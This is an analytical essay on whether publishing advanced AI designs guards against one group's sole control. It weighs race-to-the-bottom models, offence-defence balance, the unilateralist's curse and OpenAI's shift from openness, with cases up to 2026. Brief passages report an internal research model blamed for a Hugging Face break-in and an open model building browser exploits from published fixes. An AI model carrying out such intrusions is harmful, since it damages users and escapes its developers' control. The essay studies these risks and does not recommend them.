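Suppose an attack takes 6 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 60 days behind. The leader attacks on day 6, before the rival's defence is ready on day 63. If the attack instead takes 30 days and the rival is 15 days behind, the rival is safe by day 18. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty about each of these times, the chance that one party dominates is almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

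Publication can shorten the lag, but it does not make defence quicker than attack. If an attack takes 10 days and a defence 20, the first party to finish building the technology can win even against a rival that finishes the same day. If these times are reversed, a town is safe as long as it is less than 10 days behind. A shortage of complements also counts as lag. A town that needs a month to buy parts is a month behind, even if it read the design the day the Pluralists published it.

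Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attack to be quicker than defence when both sides invest little, at least in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender then has a 99% chance of fixing a different flaw from the one the attacker found. A defender who can afford to find and fix 95 of the flaws leaves the attacker only a 5% chance of finding one that still works. Poor owners are therefore the easiest to disable.

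Finding a flaw also does not protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used published security fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Publication can also make an attack harder by creating more owners, since a party that wants sole control has to divide its resources to defeat them all. If an attack on each of ten towns has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of disabling all ten is about 35%. But if all the towns built their machines from the same design, one flaw might let the attacker into all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that variety among AI systems would make it harder for one to disable all the others. The Pluralists might therefore protect the towns better by publishing several designs, or by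 publishing the principles and letting each town develop its own design.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A party that thinks another may be about to strike has a stronger reason to prepare a defence, because an undefended party that loses can never recover. Secret projects already create some of this uncertainty, and publication may add to it, since many groups could then be close to finishing.

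The model simplifies by assuming that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, that a finished defence stops every later attack, and that the parties never bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the lack of bargaining with Fearon's argument that rivals may not trust each other to keep a deal. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the three times for AI, so the inequality mainly shows what the Pluralists would need to find out.

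Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have several dominant AI systems than one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system probably won't share them, while about 10% of a large population will. As with the Pluralists' guaranteed share, this is an improvement only if that 10% gives humanity more than 10% of what it wants. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that constant fighting among the systems could destroy this advantage.

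### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers can estimate few of the relevant quantities, but one is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which only their developers can distribute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index of general ability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and seven points.

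Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in computer security. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the lag has grown since July.

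All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but a developer's own staff may have a better one. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the main cause was a research model it used only internally, according to Commey. The real lag behind the leader may therefore be longer than the published one. It is longer still for people who need months to get the computers a new model requires.

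If open-weight models lag the leader by seven months, their users would be defenceless against a leader that needed only six months to shut them out, but would have five months to prepare if it needed a year. No model is known to be able to shut everyone else out, so nobody has measured how long it would take. A lag that has been harmless so far could become decisive.

The difference in power between two projects can also grow while the lag between them stays constant. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its follower reached the crossover. When progress was slower, the same lead might have meant only a slightly better chatbot.

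Alexander argues that people who have open-weight models can use them but not improve them. If so, they cannot easily close the gap themselves. They depend on a few companies to keep publishing new models, and if those companies stop, the copies already released will fall further behind each month.

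## How spreading can raise the risk of disaster

In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the Pluralists should publish only if the risk of disaster stays below 33%. Publishing can raise that risk in three ways. It can bring competitors so close together that none of them has time to be careful. It can give the machine to people who will misuse it. And because nobody can take the design back, a single group that misjudges the danger can expose everyone to it.

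### Less time for safety

A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test. Bostrom argues that openness takes away that time by narrowing the lead. In his example, a team needs six months after building an AI to finish and test a way of controlling it. If the leading team, the Pluralists, is eight months ahead, it can do this work and still be first. If publishing cuts its lead to two months, a less careful team can overtake it during testing. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

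Some precautions make a technology less powerful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept this handicap for a while and use the time to find better safeguards, or to negotiate an agreement that stops anyone from launching the unsafe version. In a close race, a developer that accepted the same handicap could lose its lead.

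Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get less objective feedback on it, and outsiders who can examine the system may correct them. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since they have less to gain from making the system powerful. And developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry. He thinks developers should share their safety techniques freely and let outsiders supervise their plans, which doesn't require publishing everything. But this would not protect the Pluralists from the Unifiers, who could use the shared safety techniques and still have sole control of the technology.

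Bostrom thinks a close race is easier to defend from the point of view of people alive today than from that of all future generations. If extra wealth brings diminishing returns, a person alive today may care much more about having some share of a rich future than about the size of that share. But this reasoning gives little weight to people who would never be born if disaster struck.

### How rivalry reduces precautions

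Armstrong and colleagues calculate how far teams in a race lower their safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

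When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level, as an earlier section explained. A team that considers lowering s by a small amount has to compare two effects:

- **Gain:** its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Its own victory is worth s on average and another team's is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity, so winning instead of losing is worth se.
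- **Loss:** it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its victory is now more likely to end in disaster.

Teams keep cutting safety until the two effects balance, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they take full precautions. Otherwise:

**Disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en)**

The risk rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. If enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.5, the risk is 1 − 1.5/1.8, or about 17%, with two teams and 1 − 1.5/4.5, or about 67%, with five.

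These figures can replace the guesses about disaster risk in the Pluralists' decision. In this example, the Pluralists face only the Unifiers if they keep the design secret, but four other teams if they publish it. As before, they have a 30% chance of winning under secrecy and a 50% share after publication. The model would give two teams equal chances of winning, so combining its risk figures with these assumptions is only an illustration. The table uses a μ of 1.5.

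| Enmity | Risk with two teams (secrecy) | Risk with five teams (publication) | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 67% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 55% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the race between two teams is already dangerous, so the Pluralists would accept a risk of up to 44% from publishing, but publishing creates a risk of 67%. Even one extra team, for a total of three, would raise the risk slightly above that limit. At an enmity of 0.2, publishing is safe, but the Pluralists gain little from it.

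In this example, publishing is better only when enmity is below about 0.33. Deep disagreement makes the Unifiers' victory worse, which is a reason to hedge, but it also makes every team more willing to take risks to avoid losing. The earlier calculations left out this second effect because they estimated enmity and disaster risk separately.

The result depends on μ, how much capability matters. If μ is 4 instead of 1.5, the risk with five teams and an enmity of 0.9 is 11%, well below the 33% the Pluralists would then accept. But publishing could lower μ, because teams that share a design differ less in capability. With two teams, reducing μ from 1.5 to 0.9 raises the risk from 17% to 50%.

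Sharing could also reduce enmity. If it lowered everyone's enmity from 0.9 to 0.3, even five teams would take full precautions at a μ of 1.5. Such a drop is plausible for rivals who mainly distrust each other, but the Unifiers object to variety itself, and receiving the design would not change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, which is the opposite of distributing the design.

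### What the race model leaves out

The model assumes a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It therefore fits teams that share know-how during the race better than it fits people who receive a finished machine. Those people have less reason to hurry, but any of them might cause a disaster. A single winner also conflicts with the purpose of the hedge. If one of five equally placed teams still gains sole control after publication, the Pluralists have a one-in-five chance of winning and no guaranteed share.

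Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 10, the risk falls from about 1.2% with two teams to 0.3% with five, but at a μ of 1.5 it rises from 47% to 73%. For these numbers of teams and this enmity, adding teams reduces the risk only when it is already below about 3%.

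Publishing may also show teams how close their competitors are, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. In the model, two teams with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.5 face a 17% risk of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's capability, and a 48% risk if they know both teams' capabilities. The added risk from this information alone could therefore outweigh the benefit of guarding against a rival's sole control, even if no new team joined the race.

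More recent work gives a reason to doubt that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a dangerous technology. The firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level only once, so they cannot watch each other and slow down together.

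### If everyone publishes everything

Gan's own model shows how openness could end a race. Three AI laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use for research. Each gains from finishing first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In Gan's main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to benefit all three would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast.

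If the laboratories all published their findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule. No laboratory could get ahead by rushing, and each would bear the full danger of going faster because its research would advance everyone's technology.

Bostrom and Gan disagree because they imagine different kinds of openness. Bostrom worries that sharing will leave competitors close together while the last step still decides who wins. In Gan's ideal case, competitors share the last step too. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Without complete openness, adding laboratories makes each one race harder in Gan's model too.

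The Pluralists cannot create Gan's ideal case alone. If they publish their design but the Unifiers keep their own improvements secret, the Unifiers can still get ahead, because they would have everything the Pluralists know plus those improvements.

Developers near the front also have little reason to open their models. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor or, if it is behind, the smallest possible gap. A developer that opens its model gets outside help, such as bug fixes, but also helps its competitors. It should do so only if it gains more from the outside help than its best competitor gains from the open model.

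For example, if opening its model would gain a developer far behind two points of progress from volunteers and add one point to the leader's progress, it should open the model. If the leader would also gain two points by opening its model but would give five to the company in second place, it should keep its model closed. This analysis leaves out disasters, so it cannot show whether openness is dangerous. But it does suggest that laggards will publish before leaders do, which would narrow the gap between them without producing the complete openness in Gan's model.

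### An experiment on unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away.

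The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

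In a race like this, both players can be tempted into unsafe choices that leave them both worse off. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two people who always chose safety would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose unsafe development would each expect about 7. But a single unsafe choice against someone who always chose safety would be enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

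Participants took a lot of risks. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

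The clearest pattern, from a later exploratory analysis, was that people had roughly double the odds of choosing unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose safety, people who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. It did not hold for people who had just chosen unsafe development.

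The experiment supports the idea that careless competitors make others careless. It is only indirect evidence about publication, because every race had two players and nobody shared any technology. The setback also hurt only the winner. If it could harm everyone, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because others would bear most of the loss.

### Many small risks

Suppose the race is over and everyone has a finished machine. Any owner might still cause a disaster, through malice or carelessness. If each of N owners independently has a probability q of doing so, the total risk is:

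**Disaster risk = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

| Owners | Total risk if each owner's risk is 0.01% | Total risk if each owner's risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

If each owner's risk is 0.1% and secrecy carries no risk, the Pluralists could accept about 400 owners at an enmity of 0.9, but only about 45 at an enmity of 0.2. Releasing the technology to a few dozen towns is therefore a very different decision from releasing it to every household, even if the towns and households are equally careful.

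A few unusual owners can account for nearly all the danger. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and everyone else is harmless. If 1,000 people picked at random own the machine, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Training ordinary owners to be more careful would not lower that chance. The Pluralists would have to keep the machine away from the dangerous few, which they cannot do once the design is public.

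The formula overstates the danger when owners share a source of risk. If there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in the design will make every machine explode, the total risk from that flaw is 0.1% whether there are ten owners or 10,000. Bostrom notes that AI systems copied from the same template might all contain the same flaw. The risk of misuse is more likely to grow with the number of owners, because each owner makes a separate decision.

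The risk also accumulates over time, because published copies stay in circulation. If a hundred owners each have a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is 1% in the first year and 39% over 50 years. The Pluralists might find this acceptable if the protection from Unifier rule lasts equally long, but they need to compare the risk and the protection over the same period.

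Most misuse of the machine, such as reading a neighbour's letters or robbing a bank, would not destroy the country. These harms would make life after publication worse without reducing its value to zero, so they should lower the estimate of what a good outcome is worth rather than raise the estimated risk of disaster.

### Whether attack or defence is cheaper

The total risk also depends on how often defenders can stop an attack. The offence-defence balance describes how easy a technology makes it to do harm compared with how easy it is to prevent that harm. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a 0.1% chance of attempting something disastrous. If defenders stop half of all attempts, the total risk falls from 63% to 39%. If they stop 95%, it falls to about 5%.

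Defenders have to improve as the number of owners grows. To keep the risk below 33%, they would need to stop about 60% of attempts with 1,000 owners and 96% with 10,000. New owners may help, since some will use their machines for protection, but people disagree about whether they would help enough.

Optimists about defence note that most people are not malicious, so wide access gives far more power to potential defenders than to attackers. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave this reason for openness in a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Mladenovic and colleagues mention a related argument about computer security, that publishing a program's code lets more people inspect it and find its weaknesses.

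Bostrom replies that good intentions do not help if defence is too expensive. He imagines a future in which anyone can cheaply create a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, someone will probably release the organism eventually, whether by accident, in a war, to carry out a threat or because they want to destroy the world. He worries that the same could be true of computer attacks, advanced drones or a technology nobody has thought of yet.

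Outnumbering attackers helps defenders when one person's solution protects everyone, as when a programmer fixes a flaw and can send the fix to every user. It helps less when each place needs its own protection and a single failure harms everybody. If one town in a thousand fails to stop a disease, the disease may still reach the other 999. Threats of punishment deter many attackers but do little against someone who is anonymous or wants to die.

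Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would favor attackers or defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could help people invent biological weapons, or help a state find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. They also report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent AI. Even if he is right, biological weapons could remain a threat, because a state cannot hide its whole population the way it hides submarines. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

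The balance also affects how much the Pluralists need a hedge. If people can easily protect themselves without a machine of their own, the Unifiers will struggle to rule them. If nothing can protect anyone, the Unifiers' control would be hard to resist, but giving the machine to everybody would be extremely dangerous. Distribution works best for a technology that protects its owner against other owners but gives none of them a way to destroy everyone. A recipe for engineering diseases does not fit this description, but the Pluralists' machine could, since a hundred towns might read one another's messages and disable one another's weapons without ruining the country.

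### One group is enough

So far, the Pluralists alone have decided whether to publish. But other groups may discover the same design, and any one of them can release it. Suppose publishing would be a mistake, and ten well-meaning groups each estimate the danger independently. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is safe, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 20 groups, it is about 88%.

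When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The action will therefore happen more often than it should, even if all of them want what is best and make sensible estimates. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The atomic spies Hall and Fuchs were in a similar position. They decided separately to help the Soviet Union, and either decision was enough to break American secrecy.

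Groups can reduce the problem by deciding together. If the ten groups in the example decided by majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance that at least six would wrongly vote to publish is about one in 7,000. Requiring everyone's consent could instead stop them from publishing when they should. If publishing were the right choice and each group had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they would withhold the design 65% of the time.

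The Pluralists can also learn from other groups' restraint. Suppose they start out thinking that publishing is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that any group judges correctly 90% of the time. After studying the question, they are 90% confident that they should publish. If they then learn that another group with the same design has decided against publishing, the two judgements cancel out and their confidence should return to 50%. If two other groups have refused, it should fall to 10%.

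This reasoning works only if the groups disagree about facts. The Unifiers might refuse to publish because they expect to win, and their refusal would not be evidence of how dangerous publication is. A friendly neighbour with much lower enmity might also refuse while agreeing with all of the Pluralists' estimates. When groups want different things, the Pluralists need to know why each one refused before they treat its refusal as evidence. They should give the most weight to a group that fears the Unifiers as much as they do and still thinks publishing is too dangerous.

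Consulting other groups is also risky, because the Pluralists may have to reveal that a design exists, which could make the Unifiers work faster. If the Pluralists cannot consult anyone, they can still require stronger evidence before publishing than they would if nobody else were able to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend this kind of restraint for anyone who could act alone for the common good.

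### The value of waiting

If the Pluralists keep the design secret now, they can still publish it next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Bostrom likewise argues that if a closed AI project can become open more easily than an open one can become closed, starting open gives up option value.

Suppose secrecy carries no risk of disaster, and the risk from publishing is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, for an average of 25%. The other estimates are the same as in the main example. Publishing now is worth 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.41, compared with 0.37 for secrecy. A year of tests would reveal the true risk. If it is 5%, the Pluralists can publish and get about 0.52. If it is 45%, they can keep the design secret and get 0.37. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.45 on average, which is better than publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never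 publishing.

Waiting is risky if the Unifiers could gain sole control during the year. The Pluralists could then no longer publish and would get 0.1, even if the tests would have shown that publishing was safe. If the Pluralists cannot win during the year themselves, waiting is better only when the chance of the Unifiers taking control is below about 16%. A group that thinks its rival is about to succeed therefore has much less reason to wait for better evidence.

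The tests must also be able to change the decision. If the risk were either 5% or 25%, the Pluralists would publish in both cases, so they would gain nothing by waiting a year. They would also gain nothing if only publication could reveal the risk. Running the machine in a workshop might show how often it breaks down, but not how many people would misuse it.

The Pluralists could find a reason every year to run one more test, and the hedge fails if the Unifiers succeed before the Pluralists publish. If the Unifiers have a 10% chance of succeeding each year, their chance of succeeding within five years is about 41%. The Pluralists can limit this risk by deciding in advance which results would persuade them to publish and setting a date after which they will stop waiting for more results.

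## OpenAI and the release of AI models, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to spread AI widely. Their position was roughly that of the Pluralists, with Google as the Unifiers. Over the next decade, OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its best models. Interviews from the launch and emails made public by a later lawsuit show much of the reasoning behind both decisions.

### Google as the rival

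In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Google owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that many people considered the leader in AI research. A conversation with DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, gave Musk his own reason to worry about the laboratory. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of OpenAI, Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

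OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit. It promised to make its results public and its patents royalty-free, according to an article by the journalist Steven Levy quoted in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking* (pbokelly, 2015). Altman told Levy that OpenAI's technology would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Musk said many AIs would probably be better than a few.

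Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as ordinary people together restrain criminals. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor gained control of it.

This is the hedging argument, and it relies on defenders outnumbering attackers to keep the added danger small. Altman's email instead argues that someone other than Google should build AI first, which gives no reason to share the technology afterward. Altman also told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their changes. Google could therefore have used everything OpenAI published and kept its own improvements secret.

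### Careful and careless developers

Alexander replied that the founders were worrying about the wrong contest. In his view, if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superhuman AI at all, that would be a better result than people had a right to expect. He cared more about whether careful Dr. Good or careless Dr. Amoral finished first. If Dr. Good publishes his plans while still testing, Dr. Amoral can build the machine immediately, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

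*Should AI Be Open?* argues that the value of openness depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have similar AIs, and openness can prevent a monopoly. If AI improves suddenly and is hard to control, openness lets somebody start a disaster.

He argued from evolution that a sudden jump was to be expected. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but people needed only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. A modest improvement in an AI's design might similarly make it vastly more capable. This is only an analogy. Over the following decade, developers instead improved their models gradually, largely by using more computing power, and competitors stayed close behind, though a jump could still come later.

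Alexander's conclusion also depends on his feeling little hostility towards Google. He compared the feared AI monopoly with Microsoft Windows, which once seemed likely to let Microsoft take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it.

### A retreat planned early

Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, accepted much of this objection in an email in early 2016 (main passages reproduced in Willison, 2024). He wrote that if AI could improve suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. As OpenAI came closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open".

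He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

Neither point supports the hedge, which requires a developer to keep sharing the technology itself until it becomes decisive. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open as that moment approached. His reasons were sensible if he was right about the danger, but people who had counted on OpenAI to prevent a monopoly would have lost that protection when they needed it.

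Others looked for something between full openness and secrecy. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested deciding separately about each kind of information. Developers could share their goals and forecasts freely. Papers and data were safer to share than code, because rebuilding a system from a description is difficult. A developer might also publish the code that specifies an AI's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. Outsiders could then check the AI's goals without being able to run it. This would help with safety but would not give the Pluralists an AI they could use to resist the Unifiers.

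OpenAI soon had another reason to change, because it needed more money. Its founding statement, quoted by MIT Technology Review, had promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But by early 2017 its leaders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, according to a timeline OpenAI published. That July, Sutskever estimated that hardware for human-level AI would cost less than $10 billion. As a non-profit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported from the company's account.

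Musk suggested making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, to compete with Google. Altman and the others refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and received $1 billion from Microsoft. Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026) recounts these events and adds that by 2020 Musk was complaining that Microsoft had "captured" the company.

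OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. It left the model's size and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 it released two smaller models with open weights but kept its strongest models closed.

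OpenAI would have had reason to keep GPT-4's details secret whether it feared careless developers or wanted to protect its profits. As with the atomic spies, the decision alone does not show which motive mattered more.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, as Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding.

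The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the jurors first had to decide whether Musk's claims were too late and, if they were, skip the other questions on the verdict form. Musk's lawyers said they wanted to appeal and asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims so that they could do so at once. As of Mondaq's account, written in or after August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed.

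Other parts of the dispute continue. Musk and his AI company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging investors from backing rivals. OpenAI has made its own claims against Musk and xAI, and a mediator is trying to settle the whole case. In a separate lawsuit in Texas, two of Musk's companies say that OpenAI's deal with Apple unfairly excluded other chatbots. Apple settled in September, and the trial against OpenAI should begin on 15 March 2027.

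No court has ruled on the founders' motives, but their emails are useful evidence. The founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, whereas Theodore Hall explained his spying half a century afterwards. The collection is not neutral, since both sides had reasons to publicise messages that embarrassed the other. Even so, Musk and Altman both appear to have feared Google in private as well as in public.

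The founders' emails give less support to the idea that they meant to spread AI as a hedge against Google's sole control. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, Musk wanted an organisation rich enough to compete with Google, and Sutskever valued openness partly because it helped recruitment. In a message quoted by Fortune, Musk told the others, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The founders may sincerely have wanted everyone to have AI, but their private messages are stronger evidence that they wanted people they trusted, including themselves, to build it before Google did.

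### Whether OpenAI created the race it feared

The harshest early criticism was that OpenAI had made a race more likely. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI took away the comfortable lead that would have given DeepMind time to be careful. Because each team would trust itself more than the other, a team that saw its rival hurrying might release its own AI early to prevent what it considered a worse result. OpenAI's published research could also help competitors who cared less about safety join the race.

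The essay allows that sharing would be good if the research had little to do with superintelligence, but complains that OpenAI would then have diverted money and attention from people working directly on safety. Its author also reports finding nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. This is weak evidence, because the people asked were already worried about AI risk.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the race would have happened anyway. Levy's article described Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Toyota scrambling to hire AI researchers before OpenAI existed. Alexander heard from people in the field that competition was already intensifying, and wondered whether the founders had acted out of desperation. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT depends.

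This answer reduces OpenAI's share of the blame, but also its possible benefit. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% when one careful laboratory is far ahead and 15% in a race. If there was an 80% chance of a race without OpenAI, the risk would have been 13%, and OpenAI would have added two percentage points by making a race certain. If that chance was only 20%, OpenAI would have added eight points. But an 80% chance of a race also means that Google had at most a 20% chance of staying far ahead of everyone, so there was less need for OpenAI to prevent a monopoly.

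Altman wrote in his email that somebody would build AI anyway, but that could be true even if Google had no serious competitor. To defend OpenAI against the charge of starting a race, he would have needed a reason to think that several groups would compete.

Google does not have sole control of AI, and OpenAI contributed to the competition that followed. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a boom in AI that generates text and images. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Musk founded xAI. In June 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted Musk's remaining claims partly because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

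It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI caused, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Google might have moved slowly and carefully, kept its lead and abused it, or faced a different competitor a year later. Even if OpenAI did prevent a monopoly, it may have done so by building rival products, not by giving its technology away. The case would then show that competition can prevent sole control, but the Pluralists could learn little from it about publishing their design. The absence of a disaster so far also doesn't show that the added competition was safe.

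### The 2026 letter and its opponents

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, turned the openness of AI models into a national policy dispute. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions if Chinese companies had stolen American technology. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. It also noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit when governments examine open ones more closely.

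On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose a ban. They argued that a ban would weaken them and create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The industry letter described earlier followed two days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*.

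OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Musk's SpaceX, but Anthropic still had not.

The signatories argue that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can break into them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If everyone relied on a few such models, the failure of one would affect everyone. They add that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix a model's faults if outsiders can examine it. The argument resembles Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, except that it concerns the danger of a few companies rather than one.

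Many signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) observed that open models could increase AI use and so raise chip sales for companies like NVIDIA. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many people have weighed the danger and found it acceptable, though a financial interest does not make the signatories' arguments wrong.

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

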